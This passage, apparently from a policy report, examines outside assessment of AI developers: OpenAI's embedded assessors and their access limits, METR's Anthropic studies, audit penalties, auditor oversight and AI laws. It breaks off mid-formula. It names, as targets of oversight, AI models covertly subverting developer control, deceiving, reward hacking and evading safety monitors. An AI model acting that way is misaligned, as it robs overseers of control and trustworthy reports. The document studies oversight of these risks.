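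The chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in September, promising outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors and linked them to its commitments under a White House accord. The table draws on the assessors' accounts and on OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

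| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will have |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records, approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that existing tests and monitors missed | Checkpoints, records of the model's work in training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run |
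| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What a model's internal workings reveal about problems during training | Researchers inside the company, with "deep access" to models and systems |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives rewards for its results, and reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.)

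Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first claim needs evidence from rewards and training data, and the third needs logs of internal work. A test of the finished model could address only the second claim and part of the fourth.

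METR appears to have the most freedom over its methods. It sets its own priorities and decides what to search for, within the chosen training run and the agreed access. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would examine OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's terms are the vaguest, but Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

The programme offers some of the non-public information that AAL-2 requires. However, each of the four assessments covers only part of the company, and together they do not amount to a broad assessment unless somebody checks what they all leave out.

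### The terms for Apollo and Transluce

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions of Transluce's assessment. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

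Apollo is similarly free to describe its limits. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would put security or intellectual property at risk, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. The same rule applies when OpenAI asks for redactions to the published report.

OpenAI selects the staff Apollo interviews, although Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation or Apollo can confirm it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

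An attestation rule has a legitimate purpose. An employee may be mistaken, or may repeat a rumour about work they have not seen, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for the facts. But the rule gives the company the most control over findings that no other evidence supports. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, and nobody wrote the warning down, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it.

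The table sets out the main restrictions, the conclusion that each one weakens and what the assessor can tell readers about it.

| Restriction | Conclusion it weakens | Can the assessor report it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can interview | That nobody in the company knows of a serious problem | Yes |
| OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo | That the records Apollo saw are typical of the rest | Yes, including questions it could not assess |
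| OpenAI can decline to attest to what staff tell Apollo | Findings that rest only on interviews | Yes, including each refusal |
| OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests for more access | That the tests Transluce did not see are as good as those it did | Yes, request by request |
| OpenAI must approve Transluce's team | That the assessors were the most suitable people, however critical | Yes, as a condition of the work |
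| OpenAI can request redactions from both | The reader's ability to check the reasoning | Yes, if they affected the conclusions |
| Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | Any public conclusion about OpenAI's newest models | Yes, but not what it found |
| METR examines one training run | That other runs were free of the same misbehaviour | OpenAI itself says that the scope is narrower than METR proposed |

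The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could change what readers conclude. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests detect deception in every released model but miss it in an unreleased one, the public report would contain only the first finding. METR's work at Anthropic shows that including unreleased models can change a result. An earlier Anthropic document, based on released models, put the speed-up in the company's progress at 1.7 times. METR put it at 1.9 times and attributed the difference to including models that Anthropic had not yet released.

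Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and, if that fails, directly to the committee. A committee member could therefore act on a result that no regulator, insurer or customer can see. This helps only if the committee is willing to overrule OpenAI's management, since the committee cannot make the result public through Transluce.

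### Why refusals should be public

The right to report a refusal is valuable because whether a company hands over records is itself evidence about what they contain. Suppose 10% of record sets contain evidence of a serious problem, and a company withholds 80% of those sets and, for ordinary confidentiality reasons, 30% of the rest. If an assessor reports that the company withheld a set, the reader should raise the estimated chance that it contains such evidence from 10% to about 23%. If the assessor reports that the company handed it over, the estimate should fall to about 3%, even before anyone describes the contents. If the assessor can't report either way, the estimate stays at 10%.

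When an assessor lists what the company refused, readers know that the company had something to disclose, which restores the conditions for unravelling. The company then has a reason to refuse less often, because readers trust it somewhat less after each refusal.

If OpenAI keeps its promise not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, it will refuse to share harmless records about as often as damaging ones, so a refusal will be only weak evidence of a problem. But readers can't check whether OpenAI has kept the promise, and Apollo often can't either, because it doesn't see what OpenAI withholds. They should therefore treat a refusal on an important question as mildly bad news, and several refusals on the same question as worse.

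The summer pilot had weaker protection. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact it. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could not disclose the redactions independently. The summary still described serious flaws, so OpenAI did not remove all the bad news, but readers could not have known whether a worse finding had been removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future, and the terms for Apollo and Transluce provide it.

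### Do the terms break OpenAI's promise?

Critics say the programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss a problem that never reached a formal document. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

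The assessors do not claim to have an employee's access, and Transluce says its own is not comparable. Apollo argues that a truly independent assessment would require employee-level access, including to all relevant data, logs and documents, even if the developer wanted to hide them. It calls the pilot a first step. METR said in October that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

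OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that assessors have a way to get formal statements about things they learn informally. It describes the access as deep and says it covers the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

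Security concerns also justify caution. AI companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and a leaked method for training models faster could worsen the risks the assessors are investigating. Attackers target outside groups too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

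These concerns justify some of the restrictions better than others. Escorts and company devices, as in the summer pilot, make it harder to take information out of the building but don't reduce what the assessor can read. An approved list of employees adds little security if the assessor has already passed a security check and signed a confidentiality agreement, and it lets the company steer the assessor away from its critics. Slack is a harder case because it contains private and commercial conversations unrelated to safety. OpenAI could let an assessor search it under supervision for agreed subjects, which would reveal less than an employee sees but much more than a complete ban would.

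OpenAI had already dismissed three employees who worked on safety in October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three said afterwards that they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. When OpenAI announced its programme, Korbak wrote that Altman's words had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI says the programme is a first phase and that deeper assessments will follow.

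The order of events does not establish why OpenAI dismissed the three. Transluce itself says that assessors have less access than an employee, so critics don't need the dismissals to show this. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could affect what assessors learn, because employees who know that a colleague worked closely with outside evaluators and then lost his job may be more guarded in interviews. Assessors who can speak only to approved staff, and who need the company's confirmation before publishing their accounts, have few ways to reassure these employees.

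### What other companies have let METR publish

METR has worked under several kinds of publication terms, so they can be compared. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. Anthropic answered follow-up questions with non-public evidence, and METR could comment publicly on what the company had removed from the published version. METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Readers therefore knew where material was missing and had an outside opinion on whether removing it was justified.

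METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR intends to repeat the exercise regularly, whether or not a company is about to release a model, which reduces the company's control over timing.

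Requiring approval gives companies more control than letting them request redactions. Under an approval rule, a fact stays secret until the company agrees to release it, so delay and indecision benefit the company. The rule can also distort comparisons. If one company approves ten facts about its monitoring and another approves three, the more open company may look worse only because readers know more about its faults. Even so, the report covered unreleased models, which Transluce's public report on OpenAI cannot cover.

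METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic's work. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's assessment of the risks from automated AI research and found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic therefore tolerated at least one unfavourable review. But because the public sees only what assessors publish, it cannot tell how often METR or any other assessor has toned down a finding to keep its access.

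### A public conclusion with private evidence

In its later study of Anthropic, METR had excellent access but couldn't publish most of its evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

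Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to METR's statement on the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and tell readers whether they depended on removed material. The report includes a table showing which key evidence METR could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing material includes the analysis of what might slow progress, which matters a great deal for forecasting it.

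Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would worsen the risks by helping other developers go faster. This argument is serious, and it would apply even if Anthropic had nothing to hide.

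The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's own team disagreed on some points. Readers need to trust only an assessor's honesty when it reports a simple fact, such as whether a file existed, but they also need to trust its reasoning when it reports a judgment from ambiguous evidence. A second team might have reached a different answer from the same data.

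A regulator could reduce this problem without publishing anything by having a second assessor read the same evidence in confidence and report whether it agrees with the first, much like a backcheck. The company would give up little extra secrecy, since only one more small team would see material that METR had already seen.

In September, Anthropic promised to have embedded evaluators with an employee's access. Its study with METR is separate from that promise. McCandlish said the study had begun well before the promise, though he called it a good illustration of why such evaluators are useful. Earlier in the year, a METR employee also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. These projects gave outsiders deep access on particular questions, but they do not fulfil the September promise. OpenAI's terms are narrower than what it promised, but it has at least announced who its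 assessors are and what most of them will examine.

### A common minimum

Each of these arrangements was negotiated separately, so a reader comparing two reports must first compare their terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has tried to fix this with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators' work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

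Readers of that account will need to judge independence, access and transparency separately, because a single verdict on whether the assessment was independent would hide the differences between them. On independence, Transluce has editorial control and takes no fee, but OpenAI approves its team. On access, Transluce sees material that earlier testers did not, but OpenAI decides whether to grant each further request. On transparency, Transluce can publish each refusal by OpenAI but not results about internal-only models.

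AEF-1 also weakens OpenAI's argument about the lack of standards, since the forum had already published it when OpenAI announced the programme. OpenAI can fairly answer that a general standard for outside evaluation does not settle problems specific to assessors working inside the company, such as who may read internal messages. But a developer could adopt the existing minimum and negotiate only the rest. The standard's main weakness is that it depends on evaluators refusing work that falls below it. If one refuses, the developer can invite a less demanding evaluator, unless customers or regulators insist on the same minimum.

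### Protecting both sides' secrets

Many of these disputes arise because someone must read a secret to check it. Developers want to protect their models and training methods, and assessors want to protect their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem and considers solutions based on cryptography and on special hardware.

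The hardware approach uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot normally read. An evaluation could work as follows:

1. The developer and the assessor agree on a program that will run the test and report the score.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed record of exactly which program it has loaded.
3. Each side checks the record. The developer then sends its encrypted model and the assessor sends its encrypted questions.
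4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the score.

The developer never sees the questions, and the assessor never sees the model. Both must trust the maker of the hardware, and the score applies only to the model the developer loaded. To help detect whether a different model has been substituted, the enclave can also publish a digital fingerprint of the loaded model, like the digest of answers in an oblivious audit. Customers or regulators would then need a way to check that the model in use has the same fingerprint.

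Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate an answer from encrypted data without decrypting it. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the model secret. Both methods require far more computing than running the model normally, which is a serious obstacle for the largest systems.

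Fingerprints can also protect training records. If a developer deposits a fingerprint of its logs with an outside body every day, an assessor who reads the logs a year later can detect any alteration. But the assessor still can't tell whether the developer kept another set of logs or failed to record something.

These methods suit tests with fixed questions and a simple score. They are much less useful for the open-ended work that METR and Apollo do, where a strange transcript leads to a new question and then a request for different records. Brundage and colleagues suggest two ways to make such work safer. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could read it and give the assessors a summary or analysis.

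A company could have an AI read documents it would never hand over and share only the conclusions with outside assessors, but current experience suggests those conclusions may be unreliable. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the results from his team's AI agents were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. His team could check doubtful results against the original documents, but assessors who receive only a summary cannot.

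## Do penalties and supervision of auditors keep reports honest?

An assessor with excellent access can still write a flattering report, and a developer can still lie to an honest assessor. Punishment can discourage both, but only if it is severe and likely enough to outweigh the potential gain.

### How large must a penalty be?

A firm that cares only about money will not cheat on an audit if

*pF* > *G*,

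where *p* is the chance that somebody detects and punishes the cheating, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is the firm's gain from a false pass. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, traces the idea that the right mix of monitoring and punishment can control corruption back at least to a 1974 paper by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler.

Suppose a false pass is worth $100 million to a developer because it can release a product several months early. If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to outweigh that gain on average. If the chance is 25%, it has to exceed $400 million. Even if the developer also forfeits the gain when caught, the penalty at a 10% chance would still have to exceed $900 million, because the developer keeps the gain nine times out of ten.

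The EU's AI Act caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3% of their yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the cap is $600 million. A fine of that size would deter the $100 million false pass if the chance of detection were above about 17%, so it would be enough at 25% but not at 10%. A regulator may impose less than the maximum, and if developers expected to pay a quarter of it, or $150 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 67%. If a false pass were worth more than $600 million, no fine under the cap could deter it, though the Commission can also restrict a model or take it off the market.

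The chance of punishing a false claim is hard to raise because somebody must check the claim, notice that it is false, prove it and impose a penalty. If regulators check half of all false claims, recognise half of those they check and punish half of those they recognise, the overall chance is 12.5%. The penalty would then have to exceed $800 million to outweigh a $100 million gain.

### A road-building experiment in Indonesia

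Olken tested what happens when an audit becomes certain. In 2003 and 2004, 608 villages on Java were about to surface dirt roads with rock, sand and gravel, typically with about $8,800 each from a national programme. A lottery among subdistricts selected 283 of the villages for a guaranteed audit. They learned of it after the programme had awarded the money but before building began. The other 325 kept the usual chance of about 4% that a government agency would audit their project. The auditors were to read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

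To measure theft independently, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much material the villages had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken built test roads to learn how much material is normally lost during construction, then compared the estimated cost of each village's road with the village's accounts.

In a study of village road projects in Indonesia, 27.7% of reported spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected to be audited for certain, according to J-PAL's summary, *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. The fall seems to have come from villages spending more on their roads rather than from tidier accounts, although that breakdown is statistically uncertain. The effect was about the same whether auditors came both during and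 after construction or only afterwards, which suggests that the threat of an audit changed behaviour, rather than corrections made on site.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing, even though every village in the group knew auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural. Half the villages had not kept daily spending records properly, for example, and 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. Such findings look suspicious but rarely prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare, so punishment was far from certain even when an audit was guaranteed. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6%, presumably because voters could punish misconduct that went unpunished in court.

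Some officials also seem to have switched to giving relatives jobs, since the auditors inspected the accounts and the road but not the list of workers. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. The average across all households surveyed was 30%. Olken calls the evidence suggestive because officials might hire relatives who work hard. But officials' relatives were also more likely to hold the better-paid jobs, and other well-connected villagers saw no clear increase in work.

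The experiment is good evidence that the threat of an audit changes conduct. It is weaker evidence about private auditors, because the state chose and paid the auditors in this case. Olken could also dig up a road to check the accounts, and few measurements in AI are as direct.

### Who audits the auditors?

Penalties for auditors tend to be either too small to matter or too destructive to use. In 2002, a jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had practically ceased to exist. The policy analyst Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Andersen's customers abandoned it, but that governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left.

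At the other extreme, Scholl cites a fine of $745,000 for the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. For an auditor who sees a 25% chance of such a fine, the expected cost is about $186,000, and a single valuable client can easily be worth more than that.

After Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers firms that audit listed companies, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines them. Previously, large accounting firms had reviewed one another. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but they cannot choose the inspectors. The board is funded mainly by a compulsory fee, which the SEC (2026), the securities regulator that oversees it, set at $306 million for the year. Listed companies pay $280.3 million of that, and brokers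 and dealers pay the rest.

*Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* examines whether investors trusted company accounts more once inspections of auditors began. If they did, share prices should have moved further when companies announced unexpectedly high or low profits. Inspections began to affect companies at different times, depending on their financial year, their auditor and the oversight board's timetable, so the researchers could compare companies already under the new regime with companies that were not. Market reactions to unexpected profits grew significantly under the regime, so investors were treating the same news as more informative. The study measures investors' trust, not the accuracy of the accounts, but investors have a reason to judge accuracy carefully because they lose money when they trust bad accounts.

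Supervision can also weaken over time. The board's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the previous year's. According to the SEC (2026), its new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at EY, one of the large firms the board inspects. The job requires knowledge of auditing, but his appointment raises the same doubts as an AI evaluator's past work for a developer.

*PCAOB approves modernized inspections* (Vien) reports that Logothetis also plans to have inspectors spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' systems of quality control. In June the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Inspecting systems may be efficient, because a good system should prevent many errors at once. But Gujarat's certified auditors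 also had rules to follow, and only repeat measurements revealed how many of their readings were false.

Punishment can also come too late to deter. The board must keep its investigations confidential until a settlement or final decision. *Reading Between the Lines* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that, according to the SEC's chief accountant, accounting firms therefore try to "slow roll" cases, which postpones bad publicity for years. For a firm that discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $1 billion fine five years away is equivalent to a fine of about $620 million today. The SEC is hiring its own team to pursue auditing violations, and its cases can become public sooner.

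### A similar board for AI

A public board for AI evaluators could repeat a random sample of their assessments, publish each evaluator's record and ban those who falsify results. Developers could still choose their evaluators, but decision makers would learn which evaluators were lenient and could give their passes less weight. A levy on developers, like the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose for assessors, could pay for the board.

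Because the market for AI evaluation is so small, the board would have to recheck a large share of the work. If it repeated 20% of assessments at random, an evaluator that falsified all four of its reports in a year would have a 59% chance of having at least one rechecked. A Gujarat auditor who falsified ten readings faced an 89% chance. To match that, the board would have to repeat about 42% of assessments.

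A board would also have less to enforce at first than the PCAOB has. Accountants work to detailed standards, so an inspector can often tell whether an auditor broke one, but AI evaluators have few agreed methods. The board could start by checking that evaluators ran the tests they reported, described their access accurately and disclosed their conflicts of interest. It would need inspectors from the same small field as the evaluators, and developers would have to open their records to those inspectors as well as to the evaluators.

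Another risk is that a government that controlled the board could use inspections to punish evaluators it disliked. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to assessing advanced models because of their perceived ideological leanings. A levy fixed by law, long terms for board members and published reasons for each sanction would make such misuse harder, but the PCAOB shows that a new government can still change a board's leadership and budget.

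### Should licensed verifiers compete?

A rival proposal gives private companies more of the regulator's work. Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic described a version of it in 2023, and the nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar one. In Scholl's summary, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations, or verifiers. Joining is voluntary for developers, and those that a verifier certifies receive some protection from lawsuits. A verifier can lose its licence if the developers it certifies do not achieve the outcomes.

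The main attraction is that officials do not have to know the best way to test a model. Verifiers would compete to find better methods, and the government would judge them by results. Hadfield and Clark would also let a verifier impose meaningful penalties on developers. Scholl writes that in Fathom's version, a verifier's only serious sanction is to stop certifying a developer, which costs the verifier income.

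Scholl thinks competition would favor less demanding verifiers. A verifier that demands more than the government's minimum takes longer and costs more, so developers will go elsewhere. Credit rating agencies had government recognition too, yet before the 2008 financial crisis banks took risky packages of loans to whichever agency would give them the top rating. Penalties came about a decade later and never threatened an agency's survival. Customers may not correct the problem either. Someone buying a building wants strict fire safety because they could lose the building, but much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who never bought it.

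The financial evidence supports Scholl's view that a licence alone does little, as does the evidence from Gujarat, where the regulator could already decertify auditors. But the financial evidence does not show that auditors in a market must always put speed ahead of safety. American companies still chose and paid their accountants after 2002, yet markets reacted more strongly to the companies' figures once a public board inspected the audits. Honest reporting seems to depend on whether somebody checks the auditors' work soon enough for a penalty to affect their decisions.

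The timing of penalties is a bigger problem for AI than for accounting. Suppose leniency brings a verifier $5 million a year in extra business, and losing its licence would cost it $50 million. If only a major accident would expose the leniency, and the chance of one is 2% a year, the expected loss is $1 million a year and leniency is profitable. If repeat assessments would expose it with a 20% chance each year, the expected loss rises to $10 million a year and leniency is no longer profitable. A scheme that penalises verifiers only after bad outcomes could therefore fail as the rating agencies did, even if its penalties were severe.

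Scholl also argues that assigning verifiers at random, the usual way to stop developers from choosing lenient ones, would end the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. This is less of a problem than he suggests, because verifiers could compete for the regulator's approval instead of the developers'. The regulator could plant known faults in test models and give more assignments to the verifiers that found the most. A similar scheme in Gujarat combined random assignment with higher pay for accuracy, although measuring dust is much easier than finding dangerous behaviour in a model.

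### The law in December 2026

The table compares two laws in force, a bill in the US Congress and a voluntary agreement.

| | Who selects the auditor? | What follows a false statement? | Who may speak out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, which can test a model itself or appoint experts | A fine on the developer of up to 3% of turnover | Employees and contractors, under EU whistleblower law; business customers can complain |
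| California's SB 53 | The developer, with no duty to have an audit | A fine on the developer of up to $1 million per violation | Employees who work on the most serious risks |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer; the largest must also hire a licensed verifier | A fine on the developer of up to $1 million per violation per day; a verifier can lose its licence | Verifiers, and anyone reporting a serious incident, but with no protection for employees |
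| White House Accord (voluntary) | The developer | No penalty under the accord | No special provision |

The EU goes furthest in taking the choice of auditor away from developers, but only when the Commission decides to evaluate a model. NPR reports that the AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) describes draft rules from March that would give the Commission's evaluators access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers it runs on and anything the developer's own staff can reach. The rules would also let the Commission make a developer switch off logging that would reveal the tests.

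Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, finds the draft's rules on evaluators' independence too weak. They mostly cover formal ties from the past 12 months and do not require evaluators to declare conflicts of interest. By comparison, the EU's medicines agency restricts experts who have worked for the drug industry in the past three years. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, Uuk would still let people move straight from developers into evaluation until August 2028, then apply stricter rules. He would also bar evaluators from joining a developer for 12 months after an appointment, so that they could not hope for a job in return for a favourable report.

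California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. But a single $1 million fine would not deter a false statement worth $100 million to the developer, even if the developer were certain to be caught.

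The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require AI developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety plans. Developers could pay the auditor, but could not make payment depend on the result. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

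At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The report would have to describe any material limits on the verifier's access. These terms are stronger than those of OpenAI's embedded assessments. If a false statement counted as a continuing violation, the daily fine would add up to $400 million after 400 days and $1 billion after 1,000.

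The bill's penalties for verifiers are much weaker. It forbids them from knowingly misrepresenting anything material, but sets no fine for doing so. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct was the cause. The main deterrent is therefore the threat of losing the licence. A verifier would lose it if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report faults, which would offset some of the pressure to please clients. But if only two or three verifiers existed, the government might hesitate to close one, as it has with large accounting firms.

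The government could also order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier one's findings. This power comes close to a backcheck, but the bill does not specify how often the government should use it. Unless the government used it regularly, verifiers would have little reason to expect a second assessment.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, which the House referred to committees on 23 July. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. It would also stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting rules on AI developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the targeted laws as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

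For now, the main national arrangement in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

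Trump called the accord "morally binding", and AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that he suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over it. In the deterrence condition, the penalty for a breach is zero unless it also breaks another law, such as one against misleading investors. But the accord's text, published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

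Voluntary arrangements also leave developers with most of the bargaining power. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release and received four. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, suggests that independent evaluations often need at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall, but it had no legal right to more time.

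### Employees as a source of detection

Employees who report false statements can raise the chance of detection at little expense. Suppose an audit has a 10% chance of exposing a false pass, and five employees know the pass is false. If each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of detection rises to 30%, and the penalty needed to deter a $100 million gain falls from $1 billion to about $330 million. If fear of retaliation cuts each employee's chance of reporting to 1%, the required penalty rises to about $690 million. OpenAI's October dismissals may have increased that fear.

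California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees report a serious danger or a breach of the law. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. But a salesperson who learned that a test result was false might have to rely on the state's more general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not protect the outside assessor's staff either, because they are not the developer's employees. The EU's AI Act applies the EU whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and that directive also covers people who work for a company's contractors.

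The EU also lets businesses that build products on a general-purpose model complain about its developer. Uuk points out that these businesses often depend on the developer, which could charge them more or cut off their access, and that the draft rules did not explicitly keep their identities confidential. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers, although its June predecessor, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), listed whistleblower protections in its table of contents. The new bill would let anyone report a serious incident confidentially, but it would not stop a developer from firing an employee it suspected of making a report. It is also unclear whether California's protections would survive the bill's limits on state law.

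How well a reporting channel works also depends on who controls it. In Indonesia, Olken gave some villages anonymous comment forms about the road projects. The forms reduced missing spending only where schools handed them out, since elsewhere village officials could direct them to their supporters. A channel run by a developer's own managers could have a similar weakness.

Audits and reports from insiders may also partly replace each other. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) found that encouraging villagers to take part substantially reduced missing spending where no audit was planned, but the effect vanished where one was. The paper argues that a credible audit can discourage people from monitoring for themselves. If employees react the same way, a developer that brings in outside assessors may hear less from its own staff, including about problems the assessors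 have no access to.

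## How should a decision maker use a report that may have been shaped?

Penalties, inspections and reports from insiders make gaming less likely, but a decision maker rarely knows how much gaming remains. They only need to know whether there could be enough to change the decision.

### How much gaming can a decision tolerate?

In the example of the 1,000 systems, the decision maker accepts a risk of up to 5%, or one unsafe system for every 19 safe ones that pass. An honest audit passes 810 safe systems, so 810/19, or about 42.6, unsafe ones can pass before the risk exceeds the limit. An honest audit also passes 20 unsafe systems by mistake, so gaming can add at most about 22.6 of the 80 that would otherwise fail. A pass therefore supports release if gaming lets fewer than about 28% of those 80 pass.

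The same steps work for any audit. Let *p* be the risk before the audit, *r* the highest risk the decision maker will accept, *s* the share of safe systems that pass, and *m* the share of unsafe systems that an honest audit misses. The largest tolerable share of rescued failures is

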